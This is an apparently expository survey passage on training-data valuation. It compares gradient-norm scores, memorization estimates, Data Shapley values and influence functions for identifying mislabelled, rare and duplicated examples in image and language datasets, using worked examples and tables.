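If mislabelled examples tend to score high, the score could help people find them. Garima and colleagues tested this with self-influence, the sum of an example's squared gradient norms, each weighted by the learning rate. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then changed 10 per cent of the labels, each to the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability. These plausible mistakes are probably harder to spot than random ones.

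A ResNet-56 trained on the altered data reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on its own training labels, so it had learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong ones. Its test accuracy was 87.0 per cent, compared with 93.4 for the original network. Garima and colleagues computed self-influence from the last layer's gradients at nine checkpoints spread over 270 epochs and ranked the images by it. The top 20 per cent contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. Two other influence methods placed fewer than half of the wrong labels in their top 20 per cent.

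The flagged fifth of the images contained more than 4,000 wrong labels, compared with about 1,000 expected in a random fifth. But a fifth of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images, so at least 5,000 of those flagged had correct labels. That is acceptable if a person checks each one, as Garima and colleagues intended. Deleting the whole group would also remove the correctly labelled images, many of which are presumably difficult and informative.

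Two details of the experiment support averaging over time. Weighting all checkpoints equally, as the averaged score does, gave similar results to weighting them by the learning rate. Also, mislabelled deer and frogs were more prominent at epoch 30 and mislabelled trucks at epoch 150, probably because the network learns the classes at different times. A score from either epoch alone would have missed some of these mistakes.

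Pal, Wang and Chellappa (2026), in *DiffInf*, found a similar separation in photographs of faces. They sorted faces into three age groups, changed 30 per cent of the labels at random and scored each image by adding up its squared gradient norms over saved checkpoints. The corrupted images had clearly higher scores. They also write that the top 20 per cent of the ranking contained nearly all of the corrupted images, but if 30 per cent of the images were corrupted, it could have contained at most two-thirds of them.

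In both experiments, the researchers planted the errors themselves. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd call such tests contrived and doubt they are a good way to judge influence methods, since specialised tools for finding bad labels already exist. Also, the better the gradient norm is at finding wrong labels, the less sense it makes to treat a high score as a sign that an example is useful.

### The same labels in a different network

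How much mislabelled examples stand out also depends on the network's design. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, flipped 1 or 5 per cent of the labels in four image datasets and trained pairs of networks that differed only in their use of batch normalisation. After training, they measured the gradient norm of every training example. With batch normalisation, the mislabelled examples had much larger norms than the correctly labelled ones. Without it, the mislabelled examples had smaller norms that were much harder to tell apart from the rest.

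Their explanation is that the layer multiplies the error signal by γ/σ in the backward pass, where γ is its learned scale and σ is the activation's standard deviation over the minibatch. For a large minibatch and a given error, this makes the gradient of an unusual example about γ/σ times as long as it would be without the layer. One training step moves the model's output on that example (γ/σ)² times as far, because the factor applies once to the change in the weights and again to the effect of that change.

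The ratio tends to grow during training if the data contain examples that don't fit. Those examples increase γ, while ordinary examples largely determine σ. For example, in a minibatch of 256, an activation three standard deviations from the mean accounts for only 3.5 per cent of the variance.

This result concerns norms at the end of training, and an average over the whole run could differ. Batch normalisation also made the networks memorise wrong labels faster, which shortens the period of large errors and so lowers the average. Doan and colleagues compared averages over time on CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent of labels flipped, and found that at the same average loss, examples had larger average gradient norms with batch normalisation than without. The norm therefore doesn't measure error alone, and a cut-off that catches most wrong labels in one network may miss them in another.

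### Low scores for examples the model relies on

Examples that matter can also get low scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) demonstrated this with a deliberately simple case in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained networks to separate 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero with the label "airplane".

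Networks trained without the zeros misclassified test images from that collection of digits 47.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. Adding the zeros to the training set led networks to classify every test zero as an airplane, so their ability to classify zeros came almost entirely from those 150 images. Yet for most of training, the zeros had losses several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs, and correspondingly small gradient norms. None of the four influence methods tested consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential images for a test zero.

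Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. For a model with one output and a standard loss function, they prove that a lower loss always means a smaller error signal at the output. For the logistic loss, the relationship is simple:

size of the error signal = 1 − e^(−loss)

A loss of 0.69 gives an error signal of 0.5, and a loss of 0.001 gives about 0.001. An example's gradient therefore almost vanishes once the model has learned it, even if the model's later predictions depend heavily on that example.

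The zeros were also easy because there were many of them. Each update on one zero lowered the loss on the other 149, so no single image produced large gradients for long. The same was true of the twenty tabbies in the invented dataset.

Averaging over time helps a little because it includes the early steps, when the zeros still had large losses, but a long run dilutes those steps. Suppose one example has a gradient norm of 4 in the first epoch and 0.01 in the other 199, while another has a norm of 0.1 throughout. Their averages are 0.03 and 0.1, so the example the model learned at once ranks far below the one it never quite fitted. If pruning removed all the zeros for this reason, the network's accuracy on them would return to near chance.

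The experiment also shows how unreliable norms logged during training can be. Within the third epoch alone, the median loss of the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two nearly identical zeros could get very different norms if they are scored at different checkpoints.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. The five top-ranked images for a test zero were then consistently zeros. The change also helped on ordinary data. For single test images from five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they removed the training images that each method ranked highest and retrained the network. Removing the images chosen with the rescaled gradients raised the error on the test image at least as much as removing those chosen by the original methods, and usually more. The averaged gradient-norm score can't use this remedy, because dividing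 each gradient by its length would give every example a norm of 1.

Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that gradient length still matters, because large gradients change the model a lot, but they object that the usual approximations let length outweigh almost everything else.

### The case for keeping hard examples

Difficult examples can still be useful. In a theoretical paper that came before his experiments with Zhang, Feldman argued that a good model often has to memorise unusual examples. As Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey of this work, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, the argument assumes that each class is a mixture of many kinds of example, a few common and most rare. Each rare kind hardly matters alone, but together they can make up a substantial part of the data. A model that ignores them gets the corresponding test cases wrong.

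Suppose 10 per cent of all cases belong to 5,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 37 per cent of these kinds, or 1,840, appear exactly once. Together they account for 3.7 per cent of test cases. A model that does not learn from these single examples could therefore lose up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, although each one adds at most 0.002 points.

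These lone examples would tend to have high scores, like the sphynx in the invented dataset, so discarding the highest-scoring examples to remove label noise would also discard many of these lone ones. Paul and colleagues cite Feldman's argument when they warn against excluding high-scoring examples without a validation set, which is held-out data used to choose how many to exclude.

The argument assumes that few labels are wrong and that the model can't tell wrong labels from rare examples, so it has to learn both or neither. The harm from learning a wrong label depends on how common that kind of example is. If an example is the only one of its kind the model has seen, learning even a doubtful label may be better than guessing. With ten classes, a random guess is right one time in ten, so learning the label is better if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being correct. Learning a wrong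 label on a common kind of example has no such benefit, because many correct examples already point to the right answer.

Li, Luo and colleagues also describe a proof by Brown and colleagues that, for certain tasks, any nearly optimal model must retain almost all the information in its lone examples. They point out that the proof relies on extreme datasets in which lone examples play a central part, and that it is unclear how far it applies to ordinary datasets.

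Difficulty is most useful for choosing examples when labels are clean and data are plentiful. Paul and colleagues conclude that training on only the highest-scoring examples works best when an ideal classifier would make few errors, which means the data contain few wrong labels or truly ambiguous cases. Sorscher and colleagues' perceptrons met this condition, but keeping the hardest examples still helped only when data were plentiful.

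### Rare or wrong?

A rare example and a mislabelled one can have the same gradient norm because the norm depends only on how far the prediction is from the label and how sensitive the model is to that example. For example, two copies of one photograph with opposite labels have equal norms when the model gives each label a probability of one half. A large norm means that the model's prediction doesn't match the label, but we need other evidence to tell which is wrong.

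The best evidence for whether a high-scoring example is hard or mislabelled comes from similar examples. In the invented dataset, many correctly labelled dogs contradict the mislabelled dog's label, but nothing contradicts the sphynx's. One new, reliably labelled photograph of a sphynx would be more informative than any number of extra gradient norms.

Li, Luo and colleagues compare two images from CIFAR-100, a lobster against a cluttered background and a crab labelled "lobster". They argue that much research treats such cases alike, although the first calls for more varied training images and the second for a corrected label. They describe checks, which they credit to Carlini and colleagues, for separating rare but valid examples from outliers. Separately trained models tend to agree on valid examples, and a model's accuracy on them falls little under small adversarial changes to the input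 (changes designed to fool the model). Both checks take far more computation than recording gradient norms during one training run.

Rare examples don't always help, even when they are correctly labelled. According to the same survey, Xu and colleagues found two sorts of atypical example. Memorising one sort improved accuracy on clean data, but memorising the other could make the model worse on typical cases.

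Pal and colleagues edit high-scoring images of faces instead of deleting them or keeping them unchanged. They argue that deleting such an image may remove a rare combination of features from the dataset, so they use an image generator to edit the face until it fits its label, while keeping the person recognisable. They report better accuracy than from removing the high-scoring images. But the method also pushes each edited image towards a low predicted score, which makes it more typical. If the label was right but the face was unusual, the edit may remove the feature that made the photograph worth keeping.

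Paul and colleagues themselves suggest the simpler method of choosing both ends of the score window by testing on a validation set. This can show that the top 500 images do more harm than good as a group. But it can't separate the rare, correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones, because any cut-off on the score treats an example the same way whether its label is right or wrong.

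## Do the scores agree with what happens when an example is left out?

Scores that add up an example's losses or gradients over training agree fairly well with the memorization score, which compares how well models trained with and without an example predict that example's label. Much of this agreement is because both measure how difficult the example is. It is less clear whether the scores agree with an example's effect on held-out data, because direct tests seem to be rare and the effect is hard to measure.

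### Memorization scores from random subsets

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on random 70 per cent subsets of CIFAR-100, so about 2,800 models trained on any given photograph and about 1,200 didn't. If 98 per cent of the models that trained on a photograph classify it correctly, and 30 per cent of the others do, its memorization score is the difference, 0.68.

The random error of such an estimate is small. The standard error of the difference between the two percentages is at most

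½ · √(1/2,800 + 1/1,200) ≈ 0.017

on a scale where scores usually lie between 0 and 1. With the 2,000 models trained for ImageNet, it is at most 0.024.

The computation is still large. On CIFAR-100, training each model took about four hours on one graphics processor (160 epochs of about 90 seconds each), so training all 4,000 would take a single processor nearly two years. On ImageNet, each model took 100 epochs of about half an hour on eight processors, so training 2,000 models takes roughly 90 processor-years.

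Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that cut training time by a factor of 720. They trained one network on all the data, kept its internal features and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. This found 38 photographs with memorization scores above 0.25, while full retraining found 18,099. The network had already learned its features from every photograph, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer didn't remove its effect on the other layers.

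The memorization score is close to a measure of difficulty. Networks usually fit nearly all their training examples, so the probability of a correct answer after training on an example is close to 1. The score is then about equal to the probability of a wrong answer when the model trains without the example. A high score means that the model doesn't learn the example's label from the rest of the data. A measure of how long the model takes to learn an example should correlate with the memorization score.

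### A missing correlation

Paul and colleagues found no apparent correlation between EL2N and memorization scores. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, computed EL2N at epoch 20 for 1,015 images, and plotted it against memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang had supplied.

The choice of images probably explains much of this. Feldman and Zhang's paper lists exactly 1,015 high-influence pairs for CIFAR-100, each a training image and a test image from the same class. The 1,015 images are almost certainly the training images from that list. To qualify, a training image needed a memorization score of at least 0.25 and had to raise the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

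The memorization threshold excludes about 64 per cent of the training set, including all the easy images that should score low on both measures. Mislabelled images should score high on both, but the influence threshold probably excludes most of them, because learning a wrong label rarely helps with test images that correctly have that label. This leaves a narrow band of unusual but useful images, where a correlation found across the whole dataset could be much weaker.

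Later figures for other scores show how much the correlation can drop when only highly memorized images are considered. The sum of an example's losses over training has a correlation of 0.79 with memorization across CIFAR-100, but only 0.40 among the 5,000 most memorized images. For forgetting events, the correlation falls from 0.59 to 0.29. Selection may not explain everything, since a correlation of 0.40 should still be faintly visible in a plot of 1,015 points. EL2N was also measured only at epoch 20, when the network may not yet have learned many of the unusual images. The EL2N comparison doesn't show how the score relates to memorization across the whole dataset, and it didn't include gradient norms.

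### Adding up the loss

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, proposed the summed loss as a cheap substitute for the memorization score. They call it cumulative sample loss:

CSL(s) = Σₜ lossₜ(s)

where t runs over the whole of training. They chose a sum because learning is noisy. A network may get an example right in one epoch and wrong in the next, so the epoch in which it first gets the example right is an unreliable measure. The sum needs no extra passes through the network, because training computes the losses anyway.

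Summed loss is related to the averaged gradient-norm score but isn't the same. With two classes and the logistic loss, the loss and the error signal are nearly equal for small errors, but the error signal can't exceed 1. A confident mistake with a loss of 8 therefore adds about eight times as much to the summed loss as to the summed error. The gradient norm also depends on the lengths of the logit gradients, which the loss doesn't include.

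A follow-up paper, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2026), used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the loss itself. This gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel changed, with the weights held fixed. The paper's cumulative sample gradient adds up the squared length of this gradient over training.

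The table compares these scores with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores over the full training sets. The figures for TracIn and the input gradient come from Papernotes' *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, an online summary of the 2026 paper, and the others come from the 2025 paper. Loss sensitivity is an older measure of how strongly the loss changes with the input. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) proposed input curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends around an example, averaged over epochs.

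| Score | CIFAR-100, Pearson | CIFAR-100, cosine | ImageNet, Pearson | ImageNet, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Forgetting events | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Input curvature | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| TracIn | 0.71 | 0.83 | not run | not run |
| Summed squared input gradient | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
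| Summed loss | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The Pearson correlations are more reliable than the cosine similarities. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages first, so two lists of positive numbers can look similar even when their orders are opposite. For example, memorization scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and proxy scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but a Pearson correlation of −1. This matters most among highly memorized examples, whose scores are all large. For the 50,000 most memorized ImageNet photographs, summed loss has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with memorization but a correlation of only 0.21. Summed loss can separate memorized photographs from ordinary ones, but it ranks the memorized ones poorly.

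The cosine figures also vary between experiments. For summed loss on CIFAR-100 with an Inception network, the 2025 paper reports 0.87 in its main comparison and 0.70 in an appendix that compares network designs.

TracIn is the only method in the table that uses weight gradients. Its figure of 0.71 presumably refers to self-influence, since the comparison concerns an example's effect on itself. If so, it is the most direct evidence here on how a gradient-norm score relates to memorization, although self-influence and the averaged score can rank examples differently. TracIn took 26 times as much computation as summed loss and didn't scale to ImageNet.

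Good agreement on one dataset doesn't guarantee it on another. On CIFAR-100, loss sensitivity agreed with memorization scores nearly as well as summed loss did, but on ImageNet its agreement dropped to 0.17. One possible reason is that networks never learn some of the ImageNet training photographs. Such a photograph has a high loss throughout training, but its memorization score is close to zero because the model gets it wrong whether or not the photograph is in the training set.

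*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) provides some independent support for the link between slow learning and memorization. It recorded, for each example, the point in training after which the model always classified it correctly. That point correlated moderately with the original memorization score and well with Feldman and Zhang's estimate.

### What the theorems guarantee

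Ravikumar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on memorization:

average memorization ≤ (average CSL + β − ξ) / L

Here L is the largest possible loss, β is the most that removing one training example can change the loss on any example, and ξ is an offset that brings the summed loss into the right range. The averages are over a group of examples.

Ravikumar and colleagues base their proof on learning time, which they define as the number of steps until the running average of an example's squared input gradient falls below a threshold. Standard results show that the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights shrinks during stochastic gradient descent, provided the loss is smooth and the minibatch noise is limited. They show that the input gradient shrinks with it. From this they derive that average learning time puts an upper bound on average memorization, and that average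 summed loss puts an upper bound on average learning time.

Some of the assumptions are hard to satisfy. Cross-entropy has no largest value, so the paper treats it separately by setting L to 1. The stability constant β is a bigger problem. If leaving out a photograph lowers the probability of its label from 0.99 to 0.01, the loss on that photograph rises from 0.01 to 4.6, so β must be at least about 4.6. The upper bound on average memorization is then above 1, and since memorization can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound is uninformative.

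Ravikumar and colleagues show that β can be dropped under another assumption, namely that a model trained without an example has, on average, no higher loss on it than an untrained model. This is reasonable for a whole dataset but not for a group of mislabelled examples, which are the ones people most often want to find. With ten classes, an untrained model has a loss of about 2.3 on any photograph, while a well-trained model that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on a photograph with that label.

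Even a valid bound on averages doesn't show that the two scores rank examples in the same order. Suppose one example has a memorization score of 1 and a rescaled summed loss of 0.2, while another has a memorization score of 0 and a rescaled summed loss of 0.9. The average memorization score is 0.5 and the average rescaled loss is 0.55, which satisfies the bound, but the two scores rank the examples in opposite orders.

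To test the theory, Ravikumar and colleagues grouped training examples into bins and plotted the average of each bin. The points lay nearly on a straight line for both datasets, which suggests the bound is informative for groups. But averaging removes the scatter within each bin. The correlation of 0.64 on ImageNet includes that scatter, so it better indicates how well summed loss ranks individual photographs.

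Conversely, the 2026 theorem bounds the average cumulative sample gradient by a multiple of average memorization, so a group with very little memorization should have small input gradients. The two papers bound different scores, and both results concern averages, so combining them doesn't produce a ranking either.

### Input gradients and weight gradients

The cumulative sample gradient sounds like a gradient-norm score, but an example's input gradient and its weight gradient are different vectors. In logistic regression with weights w and input x, their lengths are

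weight gradient: |p − y| · ‖x‖
input gradient: |p − y| · ‖w‖

All examples share the same weights, so at any moment the input gradient ranks them by error alone. The weight gradient also depends on the length of the input, so a dark photograph, like the one of the mislabelled dog, has a smaller weight gradient but not a smaller input gradient.

In a network with many layers, the weight gradient and the input gradient can differ in other ways. The first layer's weight gradient has length ‖d‖·‖x‖, where d is the error signal at the layer's outputs, while the input gradient is d multiplied by the layer's weights. Suppose the first output is 1 times the first input, the second output is 0.1 times the second input, and x = (3, 4). Error signals of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a weight gradient of length 5, but the input gradient has length 1 for the first signal and 0.1 for the second.

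The 2026 paper shows that, for networks whose first layer has no shortcut connection around it, the input gradient's length is at most the weight gradient's length times ‖w‖/‖x‖. As in the example above, there is no lower bound. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar argument for image generators and also concludes only that weight gradients roughly control input gradients.

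The two scores also differ in how much training they need. According to Ravikumar and colleagues, the average input gradient rises to a peak and then falls during training, in step with the length of the weight vector. They recommend stopping at the peak, which makes scoring up to ten times faster than summing the loss over a full run. But the network isn't fully trained at that point. Papernotes gives its accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 63.1 per cent, compared with 74.9 at the end of training. Anyone who needs the finished model has to complete the run anyway, and can record the summed loss along the way with no extra computation.

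### Effects on the example itself

These correlations don't show that high-scoring examples help the model with new cases, because memorization measures how training on an example affects the model's prediction of that example's own label. In the invented dataset, even a perfect proxy for memorization would give the helpful sphynx and the harmful mislabelled dog the same score.

The mislabelling experiments in the 2025 paper show the same thing with real images. Ravikumar and colleagues randomly changed 10 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compared the summed losses of the mislabelled and untouched images. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher loss than a randomly chosen untouched one about 99 per cent of the time. The score that agrees best with memorization therefore also ranks wrong labels at the top very reliably.

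In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 results, memorized training images mainly helped a small set of test images. Removing the training images in the high-influence pairs of training and test images, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, lowered test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. The 888 test images in those pairs accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, and accuracy on them fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent.

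But 18,099 training images had memorization scores above 0.25. At least 17,000 of them therefore didn't raise the model's accuracy on any test image of their class by as much as 15 percentage points. Some may have smaller effects on many images, or help with rare cases that the test set doesn't contain. Others presumably contribute nothing or do harm. The memorization score alone doesn't separate these groups, even though pruning ImageNet by memorization worked slightly better than pruning by EL2N.

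Some of the measured benefit also comes from how the dataset was built. The pairs with the strongest influence, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Learning the training image in such a pair raises the test score without making the model much better at recognising new photographs.

A direct test would compare gradient norms with leave-one-out effects or Data Shapley values on held-out loss. Neither Paul and colleagues nor Ravikumar and colleagues did this, and such comparisons appear to be rare. One version of the test could use the influence estimates that Feldman and Zhang have published, which would avoid training thousands of new models. It would add up each training image's estimated influence on all the test images to get its effect on test accuracy, and compare that effect with norms logged in an ordinary run. The comparison should treat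 the size and sign of the effect separately, because the norm can be correlated only with the size.

### Ten copies of one photograph

Suppose a training set contains ten identical, correctly labelled copies of a photograph, and nothing else in the set resembles it. Of 1,000 held-out photographs, 100 resemble it, and the model gets those right if it trains on at least one copy and wrong otherwise. Removing all ten copies therefore lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

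As with the two copies of the curled-ear cat, each copy has a leave-one-out effect and a memorization score of zero. But its Data Shapley value here is 1 point, an equal share of the group's worth.

At any saved checkpoint, all ten copies have exactly the same gradient, so they have the same gradient-norm score. Suppose the gradient norm starts at 1, and each update on any copy lowers it by 10 per cent for all of them. The ten updates in each epoch then lower it by 65 per cent, and over 20 epochs each copy's average is 0.08. A photograph with no copies would average 0.44. Duplication therefore lowers the gradient-norm score to about a sixth, the Shapley value to a tenth, and the leave-one-out effect to zero.

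The size of the random subsets also matters here. If an example appears twice and each model trains on a random 70 per cent of the data, a model trained without one copy also lacks the other about 30 per cent of the time. Feldman and Zhang's method therefore gives each copy a memorization score of about 0.3 instead of zero. If the example appears ten times, a subset that lacks one copy also lacks the other nine only about twice in 100,000 cases, so the estimate is practically zero.

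Feldman and Zhang write that their measure would be closely related to the Shapley value if it used subsets of half the data, but this isn't true for duplicates. In a random half of the data, a given copy appears without the other nine only once in 512 times, so it would get a value of 0.02 points instead of 1. Averaging equally over all subsets, almost all of which contain about half the examples, gives the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value instead gives each subset size equal weight, including very small subsets, where a copy is likely to be the only one.

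Real duplicates cause similar problems. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) studied records with near-duplicates in the training data of language models. These records were much easier to extract from the models than their memorization scores suggested. The paper therefore compares a record's effect on itself with the largest effect that any other record has on it. The effect on itself is far larger for a unique record, but the two are similar for a record with near-duplicates. A gradient norm can't be used for this comparison because it involves only one example at a time.

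By contrast, copies with conflicting labels can score very high. Ravikumar and colleagues found such copies among the 32 CIFAR-100 images with the highest summed losses, including images labelled "crab" and "spider".

### Noise in the yardstick

Random differences between training runs make retraining results noisy. When Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet-50 on the same CIFAR-100 data 100 times, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points. A training example that lets the model classify one more of the 10,000 test images correctly raises accuracy by 0.01 points. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.005 points would take about 6,300 runs with the example and another 6,300 without it.

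Sharing models between examples helps, but not enough to measure one example's effect on overall accuracy. Among the 4,000 models trained on random subsets, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the estimated effect of one example has a standard error of about 0.01 points, as large as the effect. An example's effect on its own label is much easier to measure, because it can be close to 1 and its estimate has a standard error of at most 0.017. This may be one reason researchers so often compare their scores with memorization.

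Strong effects on single test images can also be measured fairly reliably. Feldman and Zhang selected high-influence pairs twice, using 2,000 models each time, and found 1,095 and 1,062. About 82 per cent of the pairs in each set were also in the other.

Noise limits how well any score can appear to perform. Suppose the true effects of examples on test accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.01 points, and the estimates of those effects have a standard error of about the same size. Even a score that predicted the true effects perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the estimates. A modest correlation between gradient norms and retraining results could come from noise in either one or from a real difference between what they measure. Repeating the estimates with new models would show how much is noise.

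### Choosing by Shapley value

Even an exact Data Shapley value may not be a good guide to which examples to keep. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, studied the usual method of keeping the examples with the highest values. On ordinary datasets without added errors, this method was sometimes no better than choosing at random and could be worse.

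The ten copies show why. Add ten more training photographs, each the only one of its kind and each needed for nine of the 1,000 held-out photographs. Each is then worth 0.9 points. If there is room for only ten of the twenty photographs, the choice of rule has a large effect:

| Selection rule | Copies kept | Unique photographs kept | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient norms | 0 | 10 | 9 |
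| Highest Shapley values | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Random, on average | 5 | 5 | 14.5 |
| Best possible | 1 | 9 | 18.1 |

The Shapley rule fills every place with copies of the same photograph, because each copy's value of 1 is slightly higher than 0.9. The norm rule leaves out all the copies because the model learns them quickly. Random selection does better than both because it nearly always includes at least one copy along with some unique photographs.

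Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to adding up fixed values. An example's usefulness depends on what else is in the selection, but its Shapley value doesn't change as other examples are chosen. They write that in practice this can lead to a selection full of duplicates or of examples from one class. They also argue more generally that Shapley values lose information, because a training set has far more subsets than examples, and the accuracies of all those subsets are reduced to one number per example. Two problems with different best subsets can therefore have identical Shapley values.

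They address this by calculating a separate Shapley value for each validation example, then adding training examples one at a time, giving less credit for validation examples that the selection already covers. This takes little extra computation once the values are known. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples took about 53 seconds. At every selection size, the method did better than ordinary Shapley selection and the other methods tested, including TracIn on the language tasks. The comparison didn't include gradient norms.

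Ordinary Shapley selection works well when the data contain many errors. Tian and colleagues added wrong labels to two text datasets, one of film reviews and one of sentence pairs, and the method's results improved as the share of wrong labels grew. A mislabelled example tends to harm almost any selection that includes it, so its Shapley value is low or negative and the method leaves it out, whereas selection by gradient norm would tend to keep it.

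## What do influence methods see that a norm does not?

An influence method compares a training example's gradient with the gradient of another loss, usually the loss on held-out data. The comparison uses direction as well as length, so a harmful example can get a negative score. Some methods also estimate how much of an example's effect survives later training. The most efficient methods add little compute to a training run, so saving compute is no longer a good reason to prefer the norm when suitable held-out data exist.

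### Dot products at every step

TracIn adds up the dot products between the gradients of a training example s and those of a held-out example v. Wang and colleagues derive the same sum from the Shapley value. They treat each training step as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the minibatch and the payoff is the fall in held-out loss. To first order, s adds η · g(s)·g(v) to that fall whichever other examples take part, so this is its Shapley value for the step. Summing over all steps gives its In-Run Data Shapley value, which describes the one model that the run produced. Ghorbani and Zou's value instead averages over models retrained on different subsets of the data.

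A second-order version also accounts for overlap within the minibatch:

value of s in one step ≈ η · g(s)·g(v) − (η²/2) · g(s)ᵀ H(v) G

Here H(v) is the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss, and G is the sum of the minibatch's gradients. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the held-out gradient is (1, 0), and the held-out loss has a second derivative of 10 with respect to the first weight. A training example with gradient (0.5, 0) has a value of 0.0375 if no other example in the minibatch moves that weight. If the minibatch also contains a copy of it, each has a value of 0.025. Each example's gradient norm is 0.5 in both cases. The correction covers only overlap within a minibatch, so it misses a copy that appears in a later step.

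Goodfellow's shortcut extends from norms to dot products. For a linear layer,

g(s)·g(v) = (a(s)·a(v)) · (d(s)·d(v))

which is his formula when s and v are the same example. The software adds the held-out example to the minibatch and gets all the dot products from one backward pass. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way, the first-order version took about as long as ordinary training and the second-order version about twice as long. The first-order estimate of a step's effect was generally within 10 per cent of the true value, and the second-order estimate within 4 per cent.

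They then computed values for a sample of about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. About 16 per cent of the texts had negative second-order values. When they retrained without these texts, the model needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Zero is a natural cut-off for a signed score, but a norm has no such cut-off. However, some of the removed texts may have had negative values only because they were unlike the held-out texts, and the 25 per cent saving doesn't count the training run that produced the values.

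Influence methods also use gradient direction to link a training example to particular other examples. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new texts on the same topic as a training text, but in entirely different words. When they ranked about 320,000 training texts by their first-order value for the new texts, the original came 146th on average. A ranking by shared words put it around 20,900th. A ranking by norm would put the original in the same place regardless of the new text.

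### A signed counterpart to EL2N

Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, simplify the dot product further. They keep the products of the layers' inputs but replace every layer's error signal with the one at the output. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the score is then

[Σ a(s)·a(v), summed over the layers] · [(p(s) − y(s))·(p(v) − y(v))]

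If v is s itself, the second bracket is the square of EL2N from a single run. A forward pass gives every quantity in the formula.

In the invented cats-and-dogs dataset, this score could separate the sphynx from the mislabelled dog. Suppose the model gives each of the two photographs a probability of 0.2 for its label, "cat". Both then have the error vector (−0.8, 0.8), with "cat" listed first, and an EL2N of 1.13. A held-out sphynx with a probability of 0.4 for "cat" has the error (−0.6, 0.6), and its dot product with the training sphynx's error is 0.96. A held-out dog with a probability of 0.7 for "dog" has the error (0.3, −0.3), and its dot product with the mislabelled dog's error is −0.48. If the photographs in each pair also produce similar layer inputs, the training sphynx gets a positive score and the mislabelled dog a negative one. This separation depends on the held-out set containing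 photographs that resemble them.

Yang and colleagues checked the method while training GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million weights. At 100 checkpoints, they used 1,000 random orderings to estimate Shapley values for a minibatch of 16 examples. Their score had an average correlation of 0.96 with these values. The full dot product averaged 0.90, and its correlation fell to almost −0.2 at one checkpoint. They argue that noise builds up as the error signal passes back through the layers, so using only the output error makes the ranking steadier. The Shapley values measure the effect of a single step, so the test doesn't show how well the score predicts the result of retraining.

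In pretraining, dropping negative examples removed only 135 examples and left the model's performance practically unchanged. In fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) with a set of film reviews, it removed about half the examples per epoch and raised test accuracy from 89.9 to 90.5 per cent.

### Correcting for curvature

An influence function estimates how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly less. At the end of an ideal training run, the average gradient is zero. Removing example s leaves the other examples with a combined gradient of −g(s)/n, and the weights move until the gradients balance again. To first order, they move by H⁻¹g(s)/n, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The held-out loss therefore rises by

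influence of s on v = (1/n) · g(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(s)

This is a dot product with the inverse Hessian in the middle. The inverse shrinks the effect along directions in which the training loss curves steeply, because moving the weights in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Suppose 1,000 examples train a network with two weights, and the second derivatives are 2 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. If the held-out gradient is (1, 1), removing an example with gradient (2, 0) raises the held-out loss by 0.001, while removing one with gradient (0, 2) raises it by 0.02. The two examples have equal norms and equal plain dot products with the held-out gradient, but their influences differ by a factor of 20.

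The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so software estimates H⁻¹g(v) instead of inverting the matrix. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this estimate can take several hours for a single test example, though a later algorithm cut the time by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Someone who cares only about average held-out loss can average the held-out gradients first and compute the estimate once.

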